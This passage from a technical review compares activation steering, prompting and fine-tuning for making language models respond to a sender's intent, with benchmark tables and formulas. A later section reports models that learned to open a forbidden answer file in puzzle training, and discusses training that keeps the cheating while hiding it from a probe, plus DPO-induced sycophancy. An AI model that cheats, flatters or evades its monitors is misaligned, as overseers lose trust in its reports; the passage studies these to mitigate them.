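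They then gave the steered model ten everyday instructions per concept and generated replies at 14 strengths. Five of the instructions served to choose the strength and the other five to test it. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, rated each reply from 0 to 2 on three questions: whether it contained the concept (C), whether it related to the instruction (I), and whether it was fluent (F). The combined score is the harmonic mean,

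O = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F),

and O is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0.

Suppose someone writes that they are proud of their birdhouse and asks how to hang it on a brick wall, while an experimenter steers the model towards recognition. Three possible replies might score as follows.

| Reply | C | I | F | Ordinary average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the birdhouse and explains how to hang it | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
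| Explains how to hang it, with an awkward "well done" | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| Praises the birdhouse at length and ignores the question | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1.33 | 0 |

An ordinary average would give the last reply two thirds of full marks even though it answers nothing, but the harmonic mean gives it zero. The experimenter has to combine the ratings for each reply before averaging over replies. If half the replies scored (2, 0, 2) and the other half (0, 2, 2), every reply would fail. Averaging the ratings first would hide this, because it would give (1, 1, 2), which has a harmonic mean of 1.2.

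However, the formula lowers the score only for failures the judge detects. AxBench asks the judge whether the reply is on the same topic as the instruction, regardless of how informative it is. Long praise of the birdhouse is on topic, so the judge could well give it a 1 or even a 2, which would raise the combined score to 1.5 or 2. For tests of intent, it would be better to ask the judge whether the reply does what the person requested.

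The table shows the average combined scores for eight of the methods and how well each method could detect its concept, measured by AUC.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | – |
| Full fine-tuning (2B model, 20 concepts) | 0.676 | – |
| LoRA | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference of means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
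| Sparse-autoencoder feature | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

LoReFT is a form of ReFT. Wu and colleagues introduced another form, ReFT-r1, which learns a single direction for both detecting and steering a concept. Across hundreds of concepts, linear probes were among the best detectors but among the worst steering vectors, so a direction that detects a concept well can still be poor at steering it.

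Prompting had some advantages in this comparison. A language model wrote a tailored prompt for each concept, using a template that called for the concept to appear even where it seemed out of place. Most of the concepts were also topics or features of wording, which are easy to request. An intent such as wanting recognition is harder to turn into something the reply must mention. But prompting led by so much, especially on the larger model, that these advantages probably don't explain the whole gap.

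Sparse autoencoder features ranked low on this benchmark, but Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) have since reported in *Steering LLMs?* that the features can steer almost as well as LoRA on it when labelled examples help to select and describe them. LoRA itself scored well below prompting, so prompting still ranks first.

### Purpose, manner and exact words

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced SteerEval, a benchmark with targets at three levels of specificity. In one example, the broad target is to express autonomy. The second level specifies how to do so, by presenting decisions as the speaker's own choice, and the third requires the word "self-authored". SteerEval has eight targets at each level in each of three domains: personality, sentiment and language features.

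For each target, they built vectors from 70 pairs of contrasting answers, chose the strength on 5 validation questions and tested on 30 others. Another language model rated the replies on AxBench's three questions, but from 0 to 4. These are the combined scores for the personality targets on Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | What to express | How to express it | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
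| Prompt without examples | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference of means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

RePS trains a vector on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Both kinds of vector conveyed a personality about as well as prompting did, but the difference-of-means vector failed completely to produce the required word. The same happened with the two other models. One likely reason is that a model is usually unlikely to write "self-authored", and steering mostly promotes words that were already fairly likely, as Shafran and Geva found.

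This is moderately encouraging for intent, which is closer to the broad targets than to exact words. It also explains part of prompting's lead in AxBench, where many concepts are specific. But the targets describe how the *model* should come across, and all the tests use single messages. The tests don't show that a vector can change the model's representation of what the user wants.

### One strength for every condition

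In practice, nobody will retune a vector for each new way of phrasing a message, so Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested each method in *FaithSteer-BENCH* at a single steering strength. They chose that strength on calibration questions and kept it fixed through three tests, which they call gates. The control gate requires the target behaviour to be frequent enough, to increase enough and to be stable across questions. The utility gate limits the loss of accuracy on general benchmarks. The robustness gate requires the effect to last when the framing or format of the prompt changes.

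Their summary for refusal covers four models and two methods: CAA, which uses a difference of means, and inference-time intervention (ITI), which derives its directions differently. All eight combinations of model and method failed the control gate. CAA passed the utility gate on all four models, and ITI passed it on none. Only CAA on Gemma-7B passed the robustness gate.

A method can fail the control gate even when steering had an effect. On Gemma-7B, ITI raised the share of correct choices on the refusal questions from 32% to 74% and still failed, because a method has to meet every part of the standard at once. That requirement makes sense for deciding whether to deploy a method, but it is a poor test of whether a direction has any influence.

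The robustness gate has a more serious problem because it can favor a method that worked less well to begin with. It divides the average probability of the target answer under the worst change of prompt by the probability under ordinary prompts. With CAA on Gemma-7B, the probability fell from 0.58 to 0.48, which passed with a ratio of 0.83. On Llama-2-7B it fell from 0.77 to 0.51, which failed with a ratio of 0.66. Both ended near the 0.5 expected from guessing between two answers, so CAA passed on Gemma-7B only because it started lower.

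A fairer measure would subtract the unsteered model's score under the same conditions before dividing. This would also show whether the model had merely become worse at understanding the altered prompt. The benchmark uses only multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't measure the quality of open-ended replies, but its rule of fixing the steering strength once is still worth adopting.

### What beating a random direction shows

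A learned direction that has more effect than random ones may not be the only direction that does. In their SteerCheck audit, Luo and colleagues compared their direction for reducing sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 960 others, all with the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. A third were random, a third lay in the space spanned by the eight main directions in which the hidden states vary, and a third came from the original examples with the labels swapped at random within pairs.

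The effect of steering along a direction depended strongly on its angle to the learned direction. Directions with a cosine of about 0.3 to the learned direction had 73% of its effect on average, and those with a cosine of about 0.5 had 85%. A cosine of 0.3 is an angle of more than 70 degrees, so quite a different vector can produce most of the same effect. Even if a recognition vector has a larger effect than every random direction, that effect could come from a related property, such as a friendly mood.

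Swapping labels can produce a direction close to the original. The invented pairs used earlier to explain the difference of means had differences of (3, 2), (3, 6) and (3, 4), which add up to (9, 12). Swapping the labels of the third pair reverses its difference, so the sum becomes (3, 2) + (3, 6) − (3, 4) = (3, 4). Scaled to length 1, both sums give the same vector. The control would therefore steer as well as the learned vector, and the experimenter might wrongly conclude that the labels didn't matter.

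Luo and colleagues call this alignment leakage. Four of their 320 label-swapped directions had a larger effect than the learned one, and all four had a cosine above 0.80 with it. The learned direction failed this comparison under the threshold they had set in advance. They kept that verdict but recommend publishing the cosines alongside such results so that readers can see how different the controls were from the learned direction. Calculating the cosines requires only the stored hidden states.

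In the audit, steering moved the model's preference by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction on at least 7 of the 128 questions. Steering with a vector for intent could likewise improve replies for most people but worsen them for a few, and an average would not show this.

A test this strict needs a positive control, which is evidence that a working direction can pass it. Otherwise, a failure could mean either that the direction doesn't work or that the test is impossible to pass. Luo and colleagues ran a version of the audit on directions that make a model continue in French, and these passed on both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. However, a fairly small departure from the statistical assumptions could have overturned these results.

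### Counting the side effects

AxBench takes account of only two side effects, irrelevance and poor fluency. In October 2026, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, introduced a suite called SteerScope with 15 measures, and used it to compare 23 methods on the same two Gemma models. Besides fluency and relevance, the suite covers knowledge, mathematics, language understanding, precise instruction-following, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. (An earlier benchmark, SteeringSafety, concentrates on side effects related to safety.)

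Yang and colleagues averaged eleven losses with equal weights and plotted the result against how strongly the replies expressed the concept. Any activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also had larger side effects. A-PSR, the most effective activation method, learns a direction for every layer and adjusts the strength at each token. On the 9B model, it raised concept expression by 1.30 points out of 2, with an average loss of 0.12 on a scale where each measure's full range is 1.

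The table gives some of the components for 50 concepts on the 2B model. The gains and losses are relative to the unsteered model on scales from 0 to 2. The last column shows how much of the improvement in the combined AxBench score remained when the prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English.

| Method | Gain in concept expression | Loss of relevance | Loss of fluency | Improvement kept |
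|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.03 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.07 | 92% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 66% |
| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 46% |

Prompting is clearly better than the difference of means here. The choice between prompting and A-PSR is less obvious, because someone who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can produce might accept A-PSR's extra losses. The overall comparison also depends on how much weight each measure gets. An application that never does mathematics could ignore the loss there. One that steers by intent would need to measure whether people still get criticism when they ask for it, which the suite does not test.

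Another reason for caution is that all the single-layer methods steered at layer 20 in both models, although the best layer can vary with the method and the target. Searching for the best layer for each method might have narrowed the gap, but it probably would not have closed it for the simplest methods, which also did badly at the other layers Wu and colleagues tried.

### What a test of intent needs as well

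A vector could do well on all of these benchmarks and still control only a tone or a habit. Before claiming that it works through a sender's intent, an experimenter should also reverse the vector, test it on people who want the opposite, and check that more than the wording has changed.

Reversing the vector means subtracting it at the same strength. In the SteerCheck audit, adding the vector changed the preference by +4.23 and subtracting it changed it by −3.90. If the vector had merely disrupted the model, adding and subtracting it would more likely have had similar effects. Subtracting a recognition vector should make the model offer more relevant criticism, and colder replies alone wouldn't show that the steering worked. The test messages must leave room for feedback to increase or decrease, because a model that already offers feedback to nearly everyone can't show an increase.

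A reversal can succeed for the wrong reason, so the test set also needs messages whose senders explicitly ask for the opposite. For example, a direction against sycophancy should help the model correct users who are wrong without making it contradict users who are right. On Luo and colleagues' 64 facts, steering improved the score in all four combinations of model and multiple-choice measure when users were wrong, so a study that tested only mistaken users would have reported four successes. In three of the four, however, steering lowered the score when users were right. The vector seems to have made the models more inclined to disagree with users in general.

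For recognition, the corresponding group is people who ask for blunt criticism. The experimenter should decide beforehand how large a loss is acceptable, for example a fall of at most 10 percentage points in the share who get criticism, and require the whole confidence interval to stay within that limit. Kwon's vector lowered this share by 70 points on Qwen2.5-3B. If the finished system would steer only after a probe detects a wish for recognition, the test should include the probe. The test set should also include practical questions, because someone who asks how to hang a birdhouse needs an answer as well as praise.

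Checking for a change of purpose is harder, and no single test is conclusive. An experimenter can use messages for which the usual words would be wrong. Someone who shares a eulogy they wrote for their grandmother may want recognition for it, but "Congratulations!" would be a terrible reply. A vector that works through intent should lead the model to acknowledge the writing in a way that suits the occasion. The experimenter can also block the most common words of praise during generation and see whether the model acknowledges what the person made in other ways.

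Another approach is to test a choice that has nothing to do with giving feedback. The experimenter could ask the model to end its reply with either "How did you feel when you finished it?" or "What tools did you use?" Neither question offers advice, so there is no obvious reason why a vector that only switches feedback off would make one more likely than the other. A model that represents the sender as wanting recognition should choose the question about feelings more often. The experimenter should run the same test with random directions of equal KL divergence, because disturbing the model may itself make one question more likely.

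### A short checklist

| Check | What a failure would mean |
|---|---|
| The effect appears on new messages with the settings unchanged | The settings suit only the development messages |
| It appears in complete, open-ended replies | The vector changes answer probabilities without usefully changing what the model writes |
| The scores agree with human ratings, preferably the senders' own | The size of the effect is unknown, and it may not be an improvement |
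| The learned direction beats random ones with equal KL divergence | The push alone could explain the effect |
| It beats directions from shuffled labels | The labels may not matter, or the controls may be too similar to the learned direction; the cosines help to show which |
| A direction known to work passes the same test | The test is too weak or too strict for a negative result to mean much |
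| Subtracting the vector has the opposite effect | The vector may only disturb the model, or the replies had no room to move |
| People who ask for the opposite still get it | The vector overrides requests and is unsafe to apply to every message |
| The effect survives when the usual words are blocked or unsuitable | The vector probably controls vocabulary or tone |
| Steering does better than a careful instruction, with side effects included | The control may be real, but this test gives no practical reason to prefer it |

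## Choosing between steering, prompting and training

Prompting is the first thing to try when the intent can be stated in words. On Qwen2.5-3B, telling the model what the sender wanted worked nearly as well as Kwon's vector, and it took one sentence instead of matched messages, a search over layers and a calibrated strength. Steering is worth the extra work only if it adds something, such as a stronger effect or finer control over the effect's size.

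Access to the model often determines the choice. A prompt works on any model that accepts text. Activation steering requires changing the hidden states during generation, which people can do when they run an open model themselves but usually can't when they use a company's chatbot. Training requires the weights, or a provider willing to fine-tune the model on a customer's examples.

| | Prompting | Activation steering | Training |
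|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Text input | Hidden states during generation | Weights, or a provider's fine-tuning service |
| Cost of setting up | A few attempts at wording | Contrasting examples and a search for the layer and strength | More examples and far more computation |
| Cost per reply | Extra text to process | Very small for a fixed vector, more for some adaptive methods | None |
| Precision | Can state details and exceptions | Suits broad qualities better than details | Can teach different replies for different senders |
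| Adjustment | Rewrite the text | Change one number | Train again |
| Inspection | Anyone can read the prompt, but its effect inside the model is hidden | Experimenters can test the vector against probes and controls | The change is spread over many weights |

### What a prompt does to the hidden states

A prompt changes hidden states too, so it can be compared directly with a vector. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, took replies that a model had written under an instruction, for example to be sycophantic. They ran the model over each reply twice, with and without the instruction in front, and subtracted the hidden states at every token i:

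Δ_i = h_i (with the instruction) − h_i (without it).

Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, whereas the length of Δ_i, the change made by the prompt, varied a great deal from token to token. On Llama-3.2-3B, the instruction changed the hidden states a lot at some tokens and very little at others. The larger changes tended to come at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery.

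Heyman and Vandeputte therefore kept a single direction v at each layer but let the strength depend on the token's own hidden state:

h' = h + αλ(h)v, where λ(h) = max(0, w · h + b).

The weights w and the constant b are learned, and α still sets the overall strength. Suppose v = (0, 1), w = (1, 0), b = −1 and α = 2. A token with h = (3, 1) has λ = 2, so its state becomes (3, 5). A token with h = (0.5, 1) has λ = 0, so its state doesn't change.

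These replacements for prompts were trained in two ways. One matches the hidden states that the instruction produces, and the other only makes the instructed replies more likely. In the persona experiments, the replacement was trained on replies that were coherent and showed the trait. It therefore learned from cases where the prompt had worked, and could outperform the prompt.

The table gives average scores out of 100 for evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. Heyman and Vandeputte adjusted each method's strength until its replies were as coherent as the prompted ones. All the vectors except the difference of means were trained to match hidden states.

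| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Fixed strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Strength varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Fixed strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Strength varies by token, all layers (A-PSR) | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the steering strength clearly helped at a single layer. With vectors at every layer, a fixed strength did about as well, so most of the gain over simple steering seems to come from better training and from using more layers. A fixed strength may be enough because the model's own layers redistribute some of the steering effect. Even when the strength was constant, the changes to the hidden states in later layers began to resemble the uneven pattern produced by the prompt.

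From layer 10 of Llama-3.2-3B onwards, A-PSR reproduced the sycophancy prompt's changes to the hidden states more closely than paraphrases of the prompt did. The single-layer methods, at the layer where they acted, were further from the prompt's effect than no steering was.

On the parts of AxBench that use layer 20, A-PSR had a combined score of 0.871 on Gemma-2-2B and 1.120 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. A-PSR scored higher because it expressed the concept more strongly, though this made replies somewhat less relevant on the smaller model, as Yang and colleagues also found. The comparison may slightly favour A-PSR, because it learned from replies written by a stronger language model, while the prompted model had to write its own.

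### Where one direction is not enough

IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as writing the answer in JSON or in lower case. Training to imitate prompts often failed on these instructions. For several kinds of instruction, it hardly brought the hidden states closer to the prompted ones, which suggests that no single direction per layer can reproduce what the instruction does. Training to produce the right replies worked better on all four models, though only slightly better on the largest. The table gives the percentage of format and language instructions that each model followed.

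| Model | Written instruction | A-PSR trained to match hidden states | A-PSR trained on replies | Instruction plus a single-layer vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 72.5 | 48.8 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 66.8 | 61.2 | 68.7 | 83.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 61.8 | 54.1 | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 85.7 | 71.3 | 71.9 | 93.1 |

Part of the failure comes from the test's design. Five of the instruction types take a value, as in "include two sections" or "include three sections", and one vector for the whole type can't encode which number the user asked for. When Heyman and Vandeputte left these types out, A-PSR trained on replies beat prompting on three of the four models.

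Steering may suit a wish for recognition, which is more like a persona than like a request for three sections. A single vector probably can't convey a more detailed intent, such as wanting praise for the joinery and criticism of the roof, but a sentence in the prompt can.

The method might also work where Kwon's vector for implied wishes for support did no better than random directions. An experimenter could write the intent out ("this person wants support, not solutions"), check that the instruction works, and train a replacement vector to reproduce its effect. Nobody appears to have tried this for a sender's intent, and it would need the same controls as any other trained vector.

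### Using a prompt and a vector together

As the last column of the table shows, adding a vector to the written instruction raised accuracy by 7 to 24 percentage points. It also lowered coherence, from 81.5 to 75.5 out of 100 on Mistral-7B but barely at all on Gemma-2-9B.

Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, found a smaller benefit on the same four models with a simpler vector, the average difference between hidden states with and without the instruction. When the prompt omitted the instruction, the vector raised accuracy on format instructions from about 10% to about 30%. It also notably improved accuracy on two of the models when the prompt included the instruction.

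They set the strength for each token by

c = z − h · u,

where u is the direction scaled to length 1 and z is the average projection onto u when the prompt contains the instruction. If z is 5 and the current projection is 2, the method adds 3u. If the projection is already 5, it adds nothing. This avoids pushing too far, but it makes the projection the same at every token, which is unlike what a prompt does.

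Steering strength can be adjusted to control the length of a reply. Stolfo and colleagues asked Phi-3 Mini for a film plot and steered it towards brevity. The reply shrank from 324 words without steering to 81 at strength 20 and 23 at strength 40. When prompts set limits of one to five sentences, adding the same vector at strength 20 made the model keep to each limit more often.

When they tried to ban words, a vector built from the instruction not to use a word made that word *more* likely, because mentioning the word had made it more prominent in the model's representations. They noticed this by converting the vector into word scores, as in a logit lens, and got the intended effect by building a vector for including the word and subtracting it. A vector built from "don't give this person advice" could go wrong in the same way, so an experimenter should check which words it makes more likely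 before using it.

Tone and topic are closer to intent than JSON is. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered 13 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters as they summarized conversations, news and scientific papers. Each steering vector was a difference of means from 100 contrasting pairs. On the smallest Llama model, the average sentiment of news summaries was −0.08 with a neutral prompt and 0.27 with a prompt that asked for optimism. Steering with the neutral prompt raised it to 0.20 at strength 1 and 0.79 at strength 2. On larger models, prompting matched steering.

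Combining steering with prompting allowed weaker steering. On the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, steering at a strength of 0.5 with a matching prompt moved sentiment about as much as steering alone at 1.5. This fits the belief account of Bigelow and colleagues, in which evidence from the prompt and the effect of the steering vector add up.

At steering strengths above 1, combining steering with prompting also reduced the quality of topic-focused summaries on one Qwen model more than steering alone did. Braun and colleagues still found that the combination gave the best balance of control and quality at moderate strengths. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) presents a newer method that adjusts at each step how strongly it reinforces the written instruction, to avoid this kind of oversteering.

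Before the summaries broke down into repetition, strong steering made the models invent facts that suited the requested tone, such as happy events missing from the article. This matters particularly for recognition, because a model steered hard towards it might praise a birdhouse for features its builder never mentioned. A test that checks only for acknowledgement and the absence of advice would count that reply as a success.

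### Internal signals during training

Training can build the desired behaviour into the weights, but it can also introduce unwanted traits. An engineer can suppress such a trait after fine-tuning by subtracting its persona vector. Chen and colleagues developed persona vectors on models with seven and eight billion parameters, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes them as differences of means that an automatic procedure extracts from a description of a trait.

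The alternative, preventative steering, adds the vector for the unwanted trait during fine-tuning and removes it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait, changing the weights to produce it would reduce the training error less, so fine-tuning is less likely to make that change.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal et al., 2026), published in November by the interpretability company Goodfire, takes a broader approach by adding a penalty to the ordinary training objective. The penalty can discourage a model from *expressing* a concept (for example, when a probe detects cheating in what the model writes) or from *relying* on it, even if the model's hidden states still represent it.

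In *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*, Booth reports that researchers gave models mathematics puzzles and a file of answers that they were told not to open. With ordinary training, the models learned to look almost every time, but a penalty based on a probe brought this close to zero. The effect carried over to chess puzzles, where the model without the penalty looked at the answers 99% of the time and the model with it looked less than 1% of the time. Booth says the models were roughly one three-hundredth the size of the largest current systems.

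For sycophancy, Fel and colleagues penalised reliance. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two replies. During DPO, OLMo 3, an open model with seven billion parameters, became much more likely to abandon its answer when a user objected. Yet a language model judge found sycophancy in fewer than 1% of the training examples, so there was little to filter out.

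Let s be the margin by which the model prefers the chosen reply, and v a direction for sycophancy with length 1. The penalty is the average of

[(∇s · v)(h · v)]².

The first factor is how much the margin changes when the hidden state moves along v, and the second is how far the state already lies along v. With this penalty, the model kept nearly all the benefits of DPO while its sycophancy stayed near the earlier level. The method also worked on OLMo models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. Preventative steering gave moderate results. Filtering the data and changing the reward for individual examples did no better than training less aggressively.

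The success depended on the exact penalty, since several other measures of reliance failed. The result is still encouraging, because *One Bias After Another* (2026) lists sycophancy among the reward-model biases that resist simple correction with linear probes. Biases towards long answers or particular positions were easier to correct.

### Training that satisfies the probe

A penalty based on a probe can fall because the model stops cheating, or because it keeps cheating with hidden states that the probe no longer recognises. Engineers who let gradients flow through the probe's score train for both outcomes. In the cheating experiments, the cheating stopped when they did this, but the original probe became much less reliable. A newly fitted linear probe could still detect the concept.

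Reliance is calculated as a product, so it reaches zero if either the model stops using the concept or its hidden states stop containing it. In the sycophancy experiment, the hidden states still contained the concept. The original direction's AUC fell from 0.981 to 0.931, but a newly fitted probe remained perfect.

Information can also remain in a form that no linear probe can read. Suppose the hidden states for one intent are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often, and those for another are (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both sets have the same mean, (0, 0), and no straight line separates them. But multiplying the two entries gives 1 for the first intent and −1 for the second, and later layers can compute something similar. Fel and colleagues found an example in an image model. After they removed the linear signal for a bird's background at one layer, a refitted linear probe had an AUC of only 0.59, while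 a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could read the background again.

One protection is to run the probe on a frozen copy of the model, as Goodfire did in earlier work on hallucinations. The copy receives only the text, so the model in training can't raise its reward just by changing its own hidden states. It could still learn wording that makes the probe give a false reading. For example, a model rewarded whenever the probe detects recognition might learn to gush. The engineer therefore needs a measure of success that was not used in training, ideally ratings from the senders.

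Recognition may not require a probe. Advice is visible in the reply, and according to the blog post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking*, probes contributed little in a small experiment where the output already revealed the cheating. An internal signal is more likely to help when the text can't answer the question, such as whether a warm reply depended on the sender's intent or only on the word "proud".

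For intent, the method would also have to work in the opposite direction. In the language experiments, Fel and colleagues trained models to rely less on a concept or express it less, but a model that ignores a wish for recognition needs to rely on it *more*. They did something similar with images, training a classifier to recognise a dog breed by its tongue when the tongue was visible and by its ears otherwise. A comparable rule for replies, in which the sender's intent determines what the model relies on, has not been tested.

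### When each option has the better case

Prompting is the best choice when the intent is easy to state, when it has details or exceptions, or when the task comes up only once. On a system that doesn't expose its activations, it is usually the only choice apart from a provider's fine-tuning service, but the developer has to know which instruction to send. A developer could run each message through a small open model, read the sender's intent with a probe, and add "this person wants recognition, not advice" only where it applies. Asking the hosted model to classify the message first is simpler and worth comparing with the probe. A general request to consider what the person wants is a poor substitute for a specific instruction, and it didn't help in Kwon's test.

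Steering makes more sense for people who run their own model and want to control a broad quality by degrees, especially if the model is small and follows prompts badly. If an instruction works but not reliably enough, adding a vector at moderate strength is a better next step than replacing the instruction. Researchers can also use steering to test whether a particular representation of an intent affects the reply, which a prompt can't show.

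Training makes the most sense when a developer has many examples and wants the same policy in every conversation. The right reply depends on what the sender wants, and examples from both people who want recognition and people who want criticism can teach a model to tell them apart and respond accordingly, without a separate probe to decide when to steer. But Heyman and Vandeputte note that fine-tuning can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards, and a mistake in the weights takes longer to undo than a badly chosen steering strength.

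## Inputs and contexts in which the same direction fails

An average improvement can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite effect, as it did in the SteerCheck audit. Suppose an experimenter steers towards recognition on ten messages and measures the change in the probability of a suitable reply to each. If the probability rises by 0.3 on seven messages and falls by 0.3 on the other three, the average change is (7 × 0.3 − 3 × 0.3)/10 = 0.12. A different vector that raised the probability by 0.12 on every message would have the same average, but the first vector makes three of the ten senders less likely to get the reply they wanted than without steering.

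Comparing one steered and one unsteered reply per message is not enough to detect such reversals. If a model replies suitably half the time with or without steering, then on about a quarter of the messages the unsteered reply will be suitable and the steered one unsuitable by chance. The experimenter can instead generate many replies to each message or compare the probabilities the model gives to two fixed answers. Most evidence on reversals comes from comparing fixed answers.

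### The first reliability studies

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect of steering on each question separately. They used 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and behaviours, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each set, they computed a difference-of-means direction in each of two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. For each question, they measured the model's score for the answer that shows the behaviour minus its score for the other answer, at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to these differences. The slope, which they call steerability, is negative when steering has the opposite of the intended effect.

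In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes. This is about as many as a vector unrelated to the behaviour would produce, so the vectors had hardly any consistent effect on those datasets. Some of the variation came from the answer labels. A model might be easier to steer towards the right answer when it was labelled B than when it was labelled A, even though the training examples used both labels equally often. The favoured label differed between datasets. Open-ended replies have no such labels, but the effect of a vector for intent could similarly depend on an irrelevant feature, such as whether the message ends with a question.

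*Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) examined how steering varies across up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Two of its three methods are meant to replace the worked examples in a prompt. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of selected attention heads on prompts with examples. The experimenter adds it to the hidden state of a prompt without examples. A task vector is a whole hidden state from a prompt with examples, and it replaces the hidden state of a prompt without them. The eleven tasks were simple, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words.

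With default settings, function vectors reached 90% of the accuracy achieved with five examples in only 20% of the combinations of model and task. A search over strengths and numbers of heads raised this to 52%, while the figure for task vectors was 35%. Even after the search, about a quarter of the combinations stayed below half of the five-example accuracy. These figures are optimistic because they use the best settings found for each combination. The third method, DoLa, which compares word probabilities at different layers, clearly improved truthfulness on the original Llama model but made no difference on Llama 3. Da Silva and colleagues found no feature of the models' architecture that explained the differences.

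Tan and colleagues had concluded that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset, because datasets ranked similarly on their two models (rank correlation 0.77). The two conclusions can both be true, because two models can have similar rankings of which behaviours are easiest to steer and still respond with very different strength, as Kwon's six models did. Da Silva and colleagues also didn't test the difference of means, so their failure rates don't apply to that method.

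Braun's (2025) master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, used 36 of these datasets again with the same Llama model. Steering had the opposite of the intended effect on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. This confirms the earlier finding, though on the same model and the same kind of question. The count also includes changes too small to alter an answer.

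Braun then tried to repair the vectors by writing better training prompts. He compared seven kinds, some with an instruction to show the behaviour and some with worked examples. None was clearly best, and with every kind 29% to 43% of the questions moved the wrong way. The vectors for a single behaviour could be very different, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. Even so, a dataset that was hard to steer with one kind of prompt was usually hard to steer with the others. This was not true of individual questions. For some pairs of prompt types, the questions that responded well to one vector tended to respond badly to the other, which suggests that no fixed set of questions resists steering. Braun concludes that the failures come from how the model represents the behaviour and that better prompts can't remove them.

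### Predicting whether a direction will work

It would save a great deal of testing if an experimenter could tell from the training examples whether a vector is likely to be reliable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, reported one such predictor, and Braun's thesis sets it out in detail. Let d_i again be the difference between the two hidden states in pair i, and d the average of these differences. The agreement among n pairs is the average cosine between each difference and d:

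agreement = (1/n) Σ (d_i · d) / (‖d_i‖ ‖d‖).

Suppose two pairs have differences (3, 4) and (3, −4). Each difference has length 5, but the second entries cancel in the average, d = (3, 0), so the agreement is 3/5 = 0.6. When all the differences have the same length L, the agreement is exactly ‖d‖/L, so low agreement means that much of each difference cancels out in the average. In Braun's most steerable datasets, the individual differences were about twice as long as their average, which corresponds to an agreement of roughly 0.5. In the least steerable datasets, they were more than four times as long, which corresponds to less than 0.25. Across the 36 datasets, higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer reversals.

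A second predictor is how far apart the two sets of hidden states lie along d. If m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the two sets along d, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations, the discriminability index is

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((s₊² + s₋²)/2).

A threshold halfway between the averages correctly classifies about 69% of normally distributed examples at d′ = 1 and about 98% at d′ = 4. Datasets with a higher d′ were again easier to steer. Trained classifiers separated the two classes with little or no overlap even in the datasets that steered poorly, so probe accuracy would again have been a poor predictor of steerability.

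Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested agreement and three other measures on 38 datasets and six newer models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

SNR = ‖d‖² / (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋),

where tr Σ₊ and tr Σ₋ are the variances of all the hidden-state entries, added up within each set. The ratio is high when the two averages are far apart compared with the scatter around them.

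The other two measures are geometric. Manifold capacity is 2/N, where N is the smallest number of dimensions in which a flat boundary can usually still separate the two sets after a random projection. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy. The table shows each measure's correlation with steerability across combinations of dataset and layer.

| Measure | Range over six models | Controlling for dataset | Controlling for layer |
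|---|---|---|---|
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 0.69 to 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Agreement | 0.63 to 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.68 |
| Manifold capacity | 0.47 to 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Intrinsic dimension | 0.16 to 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.07 |

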